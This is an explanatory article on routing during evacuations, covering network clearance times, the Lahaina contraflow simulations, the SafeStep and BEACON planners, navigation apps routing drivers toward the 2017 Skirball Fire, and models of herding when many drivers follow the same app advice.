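| Cars on A | Cars on B | Last arrival by A | Last arrival by B | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | minute 50 | none | 50 minutes |
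| 600 | 600 | minute 30 | minute 50 | 50 minutes |
| 840 | 360 | minute 38 | minute 38 | 38 minutes |
| 0 | 1,200 | none | minute 80 | 80 minutes |

Sending half the cars down each road takes as long as sending them all down A, because B needs 30 minutes to admit 600 cars and the last one drives for another 20. In the best split, both roads finish at the same time, because if one finished earlier, moving a few cars onto it would shorten the evacuation. The plan needs 360 drivers to accept the longer road, and some experimental planners try to learn how many will.

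The same reasoning shows when another road is worth opening. For $N$ cars and separate roads with capacities $c_P$, the clearance time is

$$T = \frac{N + \sum_P c_P \tau_P}{\sum_P c_P}$$

A third road that takes 30 minutes and carries 10 cars a minute would cut the town's clearance time to about 36.7 minutes. A road that takes 45 minutes wouldn't help at any capacity, because its first car would arrive after the town was clear. *Improved Algorithms* describes a method based on this idea that ranks separate routes by how quickly each could clear everyone, then adds them one at a time.

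At every minute, the 38-minute plan has also brought as many cars to safety as any plan could have by then. *An Introduction to Transshipments Over Time* (2023) calls such a plan an earliest arrival flow. It is useful in a fire because a commander doesn't have to guess whether the roads will stay open for 25 minutes or 35.

In networks with several starting points and destinations, one set of steady rates may not be best for every deadline. *An Introduction to Transshipments Over Time* gives an example with two starting points and two destinations in which no single set is best for both a deadline of 4 time units and a deadline of 6. The rates have to change during the evacuation, which makes the instructions harder to give and follow.

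### When each driver picks the fastest road

With accurate information about the queues, the drivers in this town could find the best split themselves. The first 300 cars would take A, which is the shorter drive and stays faster than B until the wait reaches ten minutes. After that the two roads would be equally fast, drivers would spread over both, and the last car would arrive at minute 38. This is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no single driver can arrive sooner by switching routes. Here it is also the system optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time across all drivers, including time in the queue.

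The two patterns often differ. A classic example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, has one road that always takes 60 minutes and another that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. Drivers on the fixed road can never lose by switching, so everyone ends up on the other one, and it then takes 60 minutes too. If only a share $x$ uses the variable road, the average time is

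$$60(1-x) + 60x \cdot x = 60(1 - x + x^2)$$

The average is lowest at $x = 0.5$. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes and the other half 30, for an average of 45. Nobody is slower than before, but a driver on the fixed road could save almost 30 minutes by switching. An app that showed everyone the fastest road would soon undo the even split. Drivers ignore the delay that each extra car on the variable road causes the others there.

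A guidance system can improve on the user equilibrium only by sending some people a slower way, which raises a question of fairness. It can still help if it diverts fewer than half of them. Putting a quarter of the drivers on the fixed road brings the average travel time to 48.75 minutes, which achieves three-quarters of the possible gain.

The choice of what to minimise also matters. In Pigou's example, the slowest drivers need 60 minutes under either pattern, so the system optimum doesn't shorten the clearance time. But if fire cut both roads at minute 45, half the drivers would already be safe under the even split, compared with none under the user equilibrium. An emergency planner should look at how many people have reached safety at each moment, as well as the average travel time and the last arrival.

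### Staggered departures and reversed lanes

The calculation for the two-road town assumes that a road keeps its full capacity no matter how many cars are on it. If that were true, officials would not shorten the evacuation by telling different zones to leave at different times, which is called staged departure. Cars would wait at home instead of in a queue, and the last one would still arrive at minute 38.

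Real roads lose flow when they are overcrowded. Lu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling for Wildfire Evacuation*, model the deadly 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii. For a congested road they use a curve that can be written as

$$f(\rho) = f_c\left[1 - \left(\frac{\rho-\sigma}{\rho_j-\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the flow at density $\rho$, $f_c$ is the road's capacity, $\sigma$ is the density at which it reaches that capacity, and $\rho_j$ is the density at which traffic stands still, about 124 vehicles per kilometre of lane. At a density halfway between $\sigma$ and $\rho_j$, the road carries three-quarters of its capacity. If a simultaneous rush kept both of the town's roads at that density, the clearance time would rise from 38 to 46 minutes, not counting the extra time from slower driving.

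A staged plan would avoid those eight minutes by releasing 30 cars a minute onto A for 28 minutes and 20 a minute onto B for 18, starting with the streets nearest the fire. That gain is illustrative and depends on how badly the roads would otherwise jam. Staging needs an early start. Some alerts in the Eaton Fire came so late that asking anyone to wait would have been dangerous. If a fire moves faster than forecast, the people told to leave last are still at home when it arrives.

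Reversing lanes, which traffic engineers call contraflow, adds capacity in the direction people need. If it let road A carry another 15 cars a minute, the town's clearance time would fall from 38 to about 31.5 minutes. On a larger network, the planner has to choose a direction for each stretch of road to make the whole evacuation as short as possible. Fire engines and ambulances still need a way in, so the planner can't reverse every inbound lane.

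### Lahaina

The Lahaina fire killed 102 people on 8 and 9 August 2023, and flames trapped vehicles on gridlocked roads. Lu and colleagues simulated the traffic from 11:00 on the first day and updated the road network as roads closed or opened. For example, power lines fell across one street at about 13:25, the fire reached the town's bypass at about 15:25, and two southbound exits opened at about 16:47.

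They then tested what would have happened if officials had reversed lanes at the northern exit between 15:25 and 16:47. In the congested scenario, reversing one southbound lane, which made three lanes out instead of two, let 685 more vehicles escape. Reversing the other southbound lane as well added almost nothing. In a less congested scenario, about 140 more vehicles escaped with three lanes and 147 with four.

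The result for heavy traffic follows almost entirely from the capacities. The roads leading to the exit can deliver at most 2,500 vehicles an hour, and each exit lane carries 1,000, so the exit needs three lanes and would gain nothing from a fourth. The third lane lets out 500 more vehicles an hour, or 683 over 82 minutes, which is almost exactly the simulated figure. If officers had needed half an hour to set up the reversal, it would have helped about 250 fewer vehicles. Lu and colleagues recommend reversing one lane and keeping the other for emergency vehicles.

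Better routing achieved much less. In the simulation, drivers at each junction split among the roads ahead in set proportions, which an optimiser adjusted to move more cars toward the exits. In light traffic, between 11:00 and 15:25, the optimiser raised the number of vehicles that left the network from 3,781 to 3,795. In heavier traffic, the number was 8,834 with or without the optimiser. Lu and colleagues conclude that optimising routes helps until the roads are saturated, but 14 more vehicles in over four hours is a very small benefit.

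The comparison may understate how much guidance could help real drivers. In the model, drivers automatically switch to any other road with room when one road at a junction fills up, even without the optimiser. Real drivers may not know about the free road, and telling them could make a difference of more than 14 vehicles. Guidance still couldn't get more cars through the northern exit than its lanes can carry. A town with one narrow way out would probably gain more from an extra lane or a second exit than from better routing software. All of these figures come from simulation, with road capacities estimated from county plans and traffic counts.

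### Choosing a route through smoke

The methods described so far need someone to supply travel times, capacities and closures. Inside a burning building, conditions can change while a person is walking to the exit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the development of SafeStep, a learned model that accounts for such changes. *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

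SafeStep measures danger by the fractional effective dose, which is the amount of toxic gas a person has breathed in as a fraction of the amount that would incapacitate them. For a single gas, in its simplest form, it is

$$\text{FED} = \sum_t \frac{C_t\,\Delta t}{D}$$

where $C_t$ is the concentration during a short interval $\Delta t$ and $D$ is the incapacitating dose. Suppose the way to the near exit takes 20 seconds, and each second in its smoke delivers 1 percent of that dose. The person arrives with a dose of 0.20. If the far exit takes 60 seconds at 0.1 percent a second, the dose is only 0.06. An algorithm that looks for the shortest path would choose the near exit, and SafeStep should choose the far one.

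The model learns by reinforcement learning, a form of scored trial and error. During training, a simulated occupant tries many routes through the floor plan and scores better for a lower dose. A neural network, here a deep Q-network, learns to estimate the total future score of each possible next step from each position, and the software directs people to the step with the best estimate. The training fires come from a NIST simulation tool. According to NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* (June 2026), sensors in a real building would supply live readings, so nobody would have to simulate the fire while it burned.

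In one test case, SafeStep's route cut the toxic dose by about 62 percent compared with Dijkstra's algorithm. In another, it found a usable route where the method based on Dijkstra's algorithm failed. On a more complex floor plan, it consistently gave routes with lower doses from arbitrary starting positions. These results come from simulated fires, and no one has yet shown that the model gets people out of a real fire more safely.

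The comparison also gives SafeStep an advantage. NIST describes the traditional algorithms as relying on current conditions, but Dijkstra's algorithm could use a fire forecast too. It would find the exact route with the lowest forecast toxic dose if it ran on a time-expanded network with the dose as the "length" of each link. Much of the 62 percent may therefore come from looking ahead and counting the dose, which doesn't require a learned model. Learning could still be worthwhile if it handles patchy sensor data better or produces a route sooner.

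SafeStep currently works only on a single storey, so it can't choose between staircases. It also doesn't yet model how evacuees affect one another. In the example above, if it sent 200 people to the far exit and the door was one metre wide, the last person would wait about 163 seconds. Waiting in the same thin smoke would raise that person's dose from 0.06 to about 0.22, more than the first people would have breathed in on the way to the near exit. The best plan would split the group between the two exits, like the cars in the two-road town.

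NIST's researchers plan to model more floors and several occupants at once. They estimate that such technologies could start to appear in five to ten years, with wide adoption depending on regulatory approval and reliability tests.

Weak comparisons are a wider problem with learned planners. *GPEvac* (2026) presents a learned planner for shootings, which its developers tested only against two methods they wrote themselves. One sends everyone along the shortest path and ignores the gunman, and the other applies simple rules for running and hiding. The developers explain that no standard test environment exists and that earlier systems depend on their own simulations. That is a fair reason, but building owners still have no good way to compare products.

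### Forecasting evacuation traffic

A planner routing evacuees by road needs to know how much traffic will already be there when they set out. In *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction*, Rafi and Hasan (2026) trained a model on hourly data from October to December 2024, collected by 1,820 detectors on main highways in the Los Angeles area. They trained it with no major evacuation in mind, but tested it on traffic recorded during the first day and a half of the Palisades and Eaton fires. This evidence is more realistic than the Lahaina or SafeStep simulations, although nobody used the forecasts to manage the evacuation.

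The model uses the last six hours of data to predict how many vehicles will pass each detector in each of the next six hours. One component combines a detector's readings with those from detectors upstream, and another tracks how traffic changes over time. The model receives no information about the fires, evacuation orders or road closures. The table gives its average percentage error for the whole network and for three highways near the fires.

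| Roads | Error one hour ahead | Error six hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| I-405 | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| US-101 | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| I-210, nearest the Eaton Fire | 12.1% | 25.4% |

The forecasts were least accurate on I-210, the major highway closest to the Eaton Fire. This is partly because I-210 carried less traffic, so an error of 300 vehicles is a larger percentage there. But its traffic also changed more irregularly, and evacuation planners would most need good forecasts for roads like this.

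Across the network, the model explained 98 percent of the variation in traffic one hour ahead. This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation comes from the difference between busy and quiet highways and from the daily rhythm of traffic, which are fairly predictable even without a fire. When Rafi and Hasan removed the component that stores the lasting characteristics of each location, the typical error rose from 435 to 593 vehicles an hour. Removing the component that shares information between detectors raised it only to 461.

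The model beat all six of the other trained models it was compared with, the best of them by less than 3 percent on the typical error. A simpler baseline would also have been useful. The fires broke out on a Tuesday, so comparing the model with a forecast that repeated an ordinary Tuesday's traffic would have shown how much it had learned about the evacuation itself.

A route planner also needs to know speed or density, not just vehicles per hour, because few vehicles pass a detector whether the road is empty or jammed. The detectors are on main highways, but evacuees may get stuck on the smaller streets leading to them. The model's road network is fixed, so the model can't represent a road closure.

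Road capacity can also fall during a fire. Rafi and Hasan cite measurements from California wildfires, in which capacity fell by about 5 percent during the 2019 Kincade Fire and by 14.2 percent on Interstate 5 during the 2020 Silverado Fire. A 14.2 percent drop on both roads of the example town would lengthen its evacuation from 38 to 42 minutes. A planner who relies on capacities from normal days should therefore allow extra time.

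Forecasts like these could already help staff decide where to post officers or when to hold back other traffic at highway ramps. An error of 25 percent matters less for these decisions than for a message telling one neighbourhood to take I-210.

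## Why did navigation apps send drivers toward wildfires?

A routing algorithm keeps people away from a fire only if its map includes the fire. In December 2017, several wildfires burned in and around Los Angeles, and the most popular navigation apps calculated routes without accounting for them.

### The Skirball Fire

The Skirball Fire broke out at about 5 a.m. on Wednesday 6 December, beside Interstate 405 at Mulholland Drive, according to Fortune (2017). The 405 is the main highway between the San Fernando Valley and the west side of Los Angeles. Carrier Management (2017) reported that parts of it closed and thousands of drivers had to look for another route through the hills. The hills include Bel Air, where residents were under evacuation orders. Farther north, the Creek Fire was forcing people from their homes near Sylmar.

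In the best-documented case, a USA Today reporter on the way to cover the fire asked Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, for a route to the Getty Center museum. According to the newspaper's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), the app suggested back streets through Bel Air via Bellagio Road, which led toward the middle of the fire. A police officer at the junction was stopping drivers, but the app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire.

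Most of the other accounts are posts on Twitter. One driver wrote that Waze had offered to save eight minutes by going through a wildfire. Another complained that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps had all missed the closure of the 405 itself, which is a simpler error. The posts don't include route logs or exact locations, so they are weak evidence of how many drivers the apps misdirected.

Police warnings about navigation apps varied in strength. The Los Angeles Times reported, and the NZ Herald repeated, that police had asked drivers to avoid the apps. The next day, an officer told CBS News that people could use them, but with caution anywhere near the fires (*Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires*, 2017). In Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police spokesperson called the warning preventive and knew of no driver whom an app had led to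 a fire.

According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), officials said that apps had routed some drivers into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) adds that officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had sent there. Both accounts could be true if the roadblocks stopped most of the misdirected drivers before they reached the flames. Neither the police nor the press traced any injury to the routing.

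On 8 December, city councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion asking the fire and transport departments to report on their efforts to work with the apps' developers. Koretz (2017) wrote that the apps had recommended streets inside evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic." He told City News Service, in a story carried by MyNewsLA, that the misdirected cars had clogged streets that residents and fire engines needed, and that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent this. The motion was still pending when Patch's *Traffic App Waze Causes Headaches Across LA County* (2018) reported on a colleague's separate complaint about the apps.

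Waze replied that its staff had worked hard on Wednesday afternoon to correct the maps. By Thursday the app listed 110 closed road segments, 13 of them identified by the city's transport department. By Friday afternoon it listed about 443, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). The spread of the fires may explain some of the increase, but a fourfold rise in little more than a day suggests that the map editors were also catching up. Waze admitted that it had trouble keeping pace with the fires but maintained that the process "worked as efficiently as it could."

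Google replied by pointing to its online map of the fires. Its web search was already using public data from California to show where the fires had spread, which somewhat weakens the explanation that nobody had the data. But USA Today found no mention of fire in the directions from Google Maps, Waze or Apple Maps on Thursday.

### Why an evacuated street looks fast

A navigation app compares possible routes and normally recommends the quickest. Wazeopedia, the manual for Waze's map editors, explains that the app also adds hidden penalties, measured in extra time, to routes it should avoid. The cost of a route $R$ is then roughly

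$$C(R) = \sum_{e \in R} (t_e + p_e)$$

where $t_e$ is the expected driving time on each stretch of road $e$, and $p_e$ is the penalty. The penalties range from seconds to hours. In 2017 the sum contained nothing for fire.

Suppose the jammed main road takes 50 minutes and a route through the hills takes 42. The app recommends the hills because that route saves eight minutes. Then the police evacuate the hills, local traffic disappears, and the drive falls to 35 minutes. The route now saves 15 minutes, so the evacuation has made the app's recommendation stronger. On an ordinary day an empty street is a good route, and the software could not tell when a street was empty because its residents had fled.

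The apps correctly calculated the fastest route, which was the goal their designers had set. The designers left danger out of that goal, presumably because the fastest route is safe enough on almost every other day. A faster computer or a more accurate traffic forecast would have found the same route through Bel Air.

The role of the empty streets is less certain than Koretz's motion implies. LAist described them as only a possible factor, and the apps' algorithms are proprietary. Residents near the 405 had complained for years that Waze sent traffic through their canyon roads, so closing the highway might have been enough to send drivers into Bel Air even if nobody had evacuated. Either way, the app needed data showing that the streets were off limits.

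That information arrived slowly. The city's transport department told LAist that reports of road closures went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before they reached Waze. The department did not work with Google Maps, although that app took some alerts from Waze. Nobody sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. One Twitter user tried to report the closure of the 405, but Waze accepted such reports only from drivers in the area.

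Koretz's "simple change" would therefore have needed a new supply of data as well as new code. Waze could already keep drivers off a road marked as closed. But an evacuation order covers an area, and Waze still asks partners, in its *Road closure information*, to describe each closure as a line along a road. To close a neighbourhood this way, someone has to mark its streets one by one.

### What the apps do now

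Google added approximate fire boundaries to its maps in 2020, with warnings for people approaching an active fire. *New ways maps and AI keep communities safe and informed* (Moore, 2021) announced a separate wildfire layer the following year. Drivers whose routes pass near a fire may now see a red banner warning that the route may be affected, according to Android Central's *Google expands its wildfire alerts across multiple European and African countries*. The banner would have helped the USA Today reporter, but it leaves the decision to the driver.

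Google uses a neural network to draw wildfire boundaries from satellite images. Google Research's *Wildfire boundary tracking* gives a resolution of one square kilometre, with updates every 10 to 15 minutes. Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas* gives a resolution of about 4 to 6 kilometres, with updates up to once an hour, though this description may be older. According to another Google help page, the real fire may differ from the outline by several miles. The outline is also separate from the evacuation zone, so a street that residents have been ordered to leave can lie outside the outline.

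Waze has gone further, though only in some places. Its evacuation-zone FAQ distinguishes between zones that authorities supply in advance and zones they draw during an emergency. By default, the app routes drivers around a zone supplied in advance, even if the detour takes longer, and drivers who want to go through must choose that route from a list. If authorities draw the zone during the emergency, the app may keep sending drivers through it until the map is updated. The advance-zone feature is a pilot in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, where planners can draw hurricane evacuation zones years ahead. For a wildfire in California, authorities usually have to draw the zone during the emergency.

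Waze may not warn drivers who are only passing through an evacuation zone. Its *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification* states that the alert appears only if the destination is inside the zone, so a commuter crossing Bel Air on the way to work would not see it.

Road closures protect drivers better. When an approved partner marks a road as closed, the closure appears immediately and Waze stops sending traffic there. According to Waze's *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures*, senior volunteer editors can also add closures by hand, street by street. Waze decides whether to give an event crisis support based partly on how many Waze users are nearby and how much media coverage the event has. A fire that started before dawn, half an hour ago, would have few users nearby and little coverage.

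Apple Maps began showing hazards such as emergency vehicles and work zones in 2022 (MacRumors, *Apple Maps Incorporates HAAS Safety Cloud to Improve Roadway Hazard Alerts*, 2022). Drivers using the iOS 26 version can report a road closure, according to MacRumors. Newer iPhone software can also display an emergency alert with a map of the danger (9to5Mac, *iOS 26.2 expanded one of iPhone's most important safety features*). These features inform drivers, but none of them is a rule that keeps routes out of a fire zone.

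### The same mistake in snow and dust

ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reports that apps again sent drivers where they shouldn't go during the Getty Fire and a Palisades Fire years before the one in 2025. It doesn't describe individual routes.

Cases involving other hazards are better described. PhoneArena's *Google Maps takes drivers down a potentially fatal route* reports that the app directed travellers onto closed or dangerous roads after record snowfall at Lake Tahoe. In November 2023 a dust storm shut Interstate 15 between Las Vegas and southern California. Gizmodo Australia reported that Google Maps offered a detour that turned out to be a desert track, and a line of cars followed it. Google apologised, but a sheriff in Arizona warned people about the app again in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars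 de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). In the desert, as in Bel Air, a main road had closed and the app had offered a small road without accounting for the reasons a sensible local would avoid it.

By contrast, no app is known to have routed drivers into the Palisades or Eaton fires in Los Angeles in January 2025, and Google (2025) was showing road closures and shelters on both its apps. The main trouble on the roads was gridlock. The Los Angeles Times (2025) found that streets in the Palisades jammed at least 40 minutes before the first widespread evacuation order, and police and firefighters eventually told drivers to leave their cars and run. Responders also gave conflicting directions. One woman, whose trip took eight hours, told KQED (2025) that police had sent her west, toward the Palisades Highlands, before other responders turned her back east.

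This is only weak evidence that the apps have improved. In 2017, commuters were looking for a way past a closed highway. Many drivers in the Palisades were instead trying to leave a community with three major roads, so an app had few shortcuts to suggest.

Closures can also leave drivers who are allowed in without a route. In a Waze forum thread, *Cannot Map Destination Due to Closures*, a user asks for a route into Pacific Palisades, where roads were closed to the public but open to residents and essential workers. A volunteer replies that there is no easy solution. A checkpoint is hard to represent in a router that labels roads only as open or closed.

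### Fire zones that no route may cross

The most direct repair is to give the router the outline of the danger and forbid it to enter. If $A$ is the forbidden area, the problem becomes

$$\min_R \; C(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \cap A = \varnothing$$

A hard constraint bars a navigation app from routing drivers through a fire zone, however long the detour. A penalty is a soft constraint, which a long enough traffic jam on other roads can outweigh. With a 30-minute penalty on the zone, the app would avoid it if the detour took 10 minutes longer but would send drivers through it if the detour took 40 minutes longer. A hard constraint can leave no route at all, so the designers have to decide what users see in that case.

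*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built on this principle. The phone app, BEACON, is meant especially for the nearly 26 million people in the United States with limited English, since more than 80 percent of official alerts go out only in English. It takes fire perimeters and evacuation zones from Watch Duty, adds reported accidents and road closures, and sends them all to an open routing service as areas or points to avoid. The service then looks for the shortest permitted route to a shelter, with stops if the user needs to collect someone.

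If no route with those stops exists, BEACON drops them and tells the user. If there is no permitted route to any shelter, it notifies the user and tells them to call 911. The language model that chats with the user doesn't choose the roads. Its instructions state either that a safe route is on the map or that none could be found, and it explains this in the language the user last wrote in. This division of work is sensible because a language model could invent a plausible detour, and following it could be deadly.

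BEACON also tries to avoid places where a fire could spread easily. It uses an hourly index from weather data:

$$\text{HWP} = 0.213\,G^{1.5}\,\text{VPD}^{0.73}\,(1-M)^{5.1}\,S$$

Here $G$ is the speed of wind gusts, VPD measures how dry the air is, $M$ is soil moisture on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ reduces the index where there is snow. Doubling the gust speed multiplies the index by about 2.8. The software rejects a route if too much of it runs through areas with a high index. But the weather grid has cells about 3 kilometres wide, and BEACON smooths the index over a square about 27 kilometres wide. The index may help in choosing between distant shelters, but it is too coarse to distinguish between two streets in the same neighbourhood.

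Kulkarni and colleagues tested BEACON on data from Colorado, where nine fires each burned more than 1,000 acres between July and September 2025. Near an active fire in Montrose County, BEACON's routes consistently avoided every mapped fire area, while the commercial routing services they tried returned routes through areas the researchers had asked them to exclude. The results are qualitative and don't include the number of routes or the length of the detours, and nobody used the app to escape a fire.

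The comparison doesn't apply to every commercial router. The mapping company HERE offers one that accepts up to 20 polygons to avoid, each with at most 16 corners, according to Soekianto's *Personalized navigation*. A ragged fire edge needs more corners than that. Whoever simplifies it should draw the line outside the fire so that the avoided area includes every burning street.

A more serious problem is that BEACON's forbidden area includes evacuation zones. Read literally, the rule leaves anyone who starts inside one without a permitted route, and these are the people who most need to leave. Kulkarni and colleagues say the app generates routes for them but don't explain how it does so under this rule. One solution would be to let a route leave the zone where the user starts but never re-enter it, and to keep the fire itself forbidden throughout.

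### When the perimeter is old

A hard constraint would probably have fixed the Bel Air problem. The evacuation area was public on the day of the fire, and Fortune described it in an article for general readers, so someone only had to put it into the router.

The guarantee covers nothing beyond the polygons supplied, however. If a perimeter is an hour old, the router will avoid the place where the fire was an hour ago and may send a driver across the place where it is now. The driver also needs time to get there. For a fire advancing at speed $v$, a perimeter of age $a$ and a driver who reaches the nearest stretch of road after a time $\tau$, the forbidden area should extend beyond the perimeter by at least

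$$b = v\,(a + \tau)$$

If a fire spreads at two miles an hour, for example, a 15-minute drive needs a margin of one mile when the mapped perimeter is 15 minutes old. The margin grows to two and a half miles when the perimeter is an hour old, before any allowance for mapping errors.

A wider margin can rule out roads that are still passable. In a community with three ways out, two and a half miles may cover all of them, and the app would then tell everyone that no safe route exists. Thousands of people might call 911 at once, and some who could have driven out might stay at home. When every road carries some risk, a score for exposure to heat and smoke could identify the least dangerous one, which a yes-or-no constraint can't do. SafeStep compares routes in a similar way, by toxic dose.

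The margin also doesn't account for embers that start new fires well ahead of the front. During the spot fires in west Altadena, a router that relied on official zones and the satellite outline of the main front would have treated streets there as open for most of the night.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether BEACON degrades gracefully when the language model fails, the chat memory is unreachable or no route exists, all of which the software can detect. Their tests don't cover an outdated fire perimeter, which arrives in the same format as a fresh one and produces a normal-looking route. At a minimum, the app should show the perimeter's age next to the route and recheck the road ahead while the user is driving.

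## What happens when everyone follows the same advice?

A router with a perfect map of the fire can still cause a jam, because it usually chooses each driver's route separately. If a thousand people ask for the quickest way out and all get the same route, it soon fills with traffic and is no longer the quickest, a problem called herding.

### Two equal roads

Suppose two equal roads lead out of a town, each able to carry 30 cars a minute, and 50 cars a minute arrive at the fork. Together the roads can carry 60, so nobody needs to queue. An app measures both queues every five minutes and sends all drivers to the road with the shorter queue until the next measurement.

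Both roads start empty and the app picks road A. Fifty cars a minute join it and 30 leave, so by minute 5, 100 cars are queued there. The new measurement shows that road B is empty, so the app sends everyone there. By minute 10, A has cleared and B has a queue of 100. The app switches back to A, and the queues keep alternating.

| Advice | Longest queue | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| All to the shorter queue, updated every 5 minutes | 100 cars | 3 min 20 s |
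| All to the shorter queue, updated every 10 minutes | 200 cars | 6 min 40 s |
| Half to each road | none | none |

The app's advice is correct each time it switches. Two minutes later, both queues have 40 cars, and for the next three minutes the app sends drivers to the longer one. Once the alternation is under way, 60 percent of drivers get the wrong advice, even though the data is never more than five minutes old.

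Even a wait of a few minutes can be serious, because the queue could block junctions behind the fork. At the standstill density in the Lahaina model, 200 cars would fill 1.6 kilometres of lane. Real roads also carry fewer cars per hour when they are overcrowded, which this example ignores.

The size of the queue depends on compliance. If a share $s$ of drivers obey the app and the rest split evenly, the recommended road receives $25(1+s)$ cars a minute, which stays within its capacity if at most 20 percent obey. With five-minute updates and 50 percent compliance, the queue peaks at about 38 cars. An app can therefore work well for years with few users and start causing jams when it becomes popular.

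### Why traffic swings in one model and settles in another

Real drivers don't all switch at once. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled drivers who lean toward the faster of two identical roads but see travel times that are out of date by a delay $\tau$. The share choosing road A is

$$r(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,[T_A(t-\tau)-T_B(t-\tau)]}}$$

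where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the travel times and $\beta$ is the strength of the drivers' reaction. If the delay is short, an imbalance between the roads fades. Beyond a critical delay, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the swings grow until both roads jam.

At about 85 percent of the roads' combined capacity, the critical delay in these equations is roughly 5.5 times the driving time on an empty road. For a road that takes ten minutes to drive when empty, the data could be almost an hour old. If drivers reacted five times as strongly, the limit would fall to about seven minutes. For an app whose users nearly all take the fastest route, the limit is probably closer to seven minutes than to an hour.

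Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found swings without any delay in the data. In their model, the share of drivers on each road changes gradually, at a rate that depends on the current difference in cost. For two congested roads the equations are

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda(1-2r), \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r)\,z$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of arrivals, $r$ is the share choosing road A, and $z$ is how much fuller road B is than road A. While B is fuller, more and more drivers choose A. When the two roads are level again, most drivers are still choosing A, so A becomes the fuller road and the process reverses. Throughout the cycle, the quantity

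$$\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \lambda\,[\ln r + \ln(1-r)]$$

stays constant, which means the swings neither grow nor fade. (The paper prints a minus sign between the logarithms, but its own derivation needs a plus.)

The swings persist because a congested road lets out the same number of cars per minute however many are on it. In free-flowing traffic, a fuller road lets out more cars per minute, and the swings in the two-road model die out. The result is therefore more limited than the paper suggests. If arrivals stay below the roads' joint capacity, both queues shrink until traffic flows freely, and the swings should then stop. An endless cycle needs arrivals that match or exceed capacity, which can be normal in an evacuation until most people have left. Larger networks may cycle under a wider range of conditions, since Bianchin and Pasqualetti's simulation of seven roads kept cycling even though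 none of the roads had a capacity limit.

They also compared the model with detector data from two parallel freeways in southern California, State Route 60 and Interstate 10, on 6 March 2020, and judged the model consistent with the data. This is weak evidence that apps affected traffic, because it covers one day, the match was judged by eye, and the detectors don't record who was using an app. An accident or a change in demand could have produced similar swings.

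Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, reached the opposite result for two roads. They proved that traffic converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. Their drivers respond at once to current travel times, so when the times become equal, no surplus of drivers is still heading for the road that used to be faster. Cars also can't crowd onto a full road. The flow that enters road $l$ is

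$$f_l^{\text{in}} = \min\{\Phi R_l,\; s_l\}$$

where $\Phi$ is the total demand, $R_l$ is the share of drivers who want the road, and $s_l$ is the flow it can accept. Any excess waits on an access road.

Even when traffic is stable, the excess cars may wait indefinitely, which Toso and colleagues call partial demand transfer. In their example, a short road can carry 900 cars an hour and a longer one 1,800, and 2,100 drivers an hour want to leave. Without an app, a third of drivers choose the short road and everyone gets through. If app users nearly always take the road shown as faster, the short road fills up once about 15 percent of drivers use the app.

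When more than about 42 percent of drivers use the app, 1,286 cars an hour head for the short road in the formulas, so 386 an hour pile up at the entrance while the long road runs at less than half its capacity. The app doesn't correct this because its travel times leave out the queue to get onto the roads, so both roads appear to take seven minutes. When app users react only weakly to differences in travel time, the problem appears only if almost everyone uses the app.

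Toso and colleagues checked the result in Aimsun, a commercial simulator that models individual cars. As app use grew, the short road again filled up and fewer cars entered the two roads, but the queue on the access road levelled off instead of growing without limit. Total travel time on the two roads fell at high app use because fewer cars were on them. Control room staff who watched only this figure would see an improvement while residents were stuck in their own streets.

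| Model | How drivers respond | What happens at a full road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krall and colleagues | at once, to old travel times | fewer cars get out | growing swings if the delay is long |
| Bianchin and Pasqualetti | gradually, to current costs | cars keep entering and leave at a fixed rate | lasting swings |
| Toso and colleagues | at once, to current travel times | extra cars wait at the entrance | a stable state that may leave cars behind |

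The models don't contradict one another, and an evacuation could produce both problems at the same fork. Apps take time to update and drivers take time to reach the junction, which makes traffic more likely to swing between routes. Partial demand transfer is more likely when the app doesn't measure a queue on side streets. Adding the entrance queue to the displayed travel time would help with the side streets, but queues take time to build and clear, so some of the lag would return.

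### When more information makes everyone slower

Advice can also backfire when conditions are steady, the data is perfect and there is no lag. Suppose two routes lead out of a town, each with a narrow stretch and a wide one. A narrow stretch takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of all drivers using it, and a wide stretch always takes 20 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. If drivers split evenly, everyone takes 10 + 20 = 30 minutes.

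Now suppose a back street joins the two narrow stretches and takes almost no time. The first driver to use it avoids both wide stretches and arrives after about 20 minutes. When everyone uses it, each narrow stretch takes 20 minutes and the trip takes 40. Nobody can save time by going back to a wide stretch, so this is a user equilibrium. Adding the back street has made everyone's trip longer, which is known as Braess's paradox.

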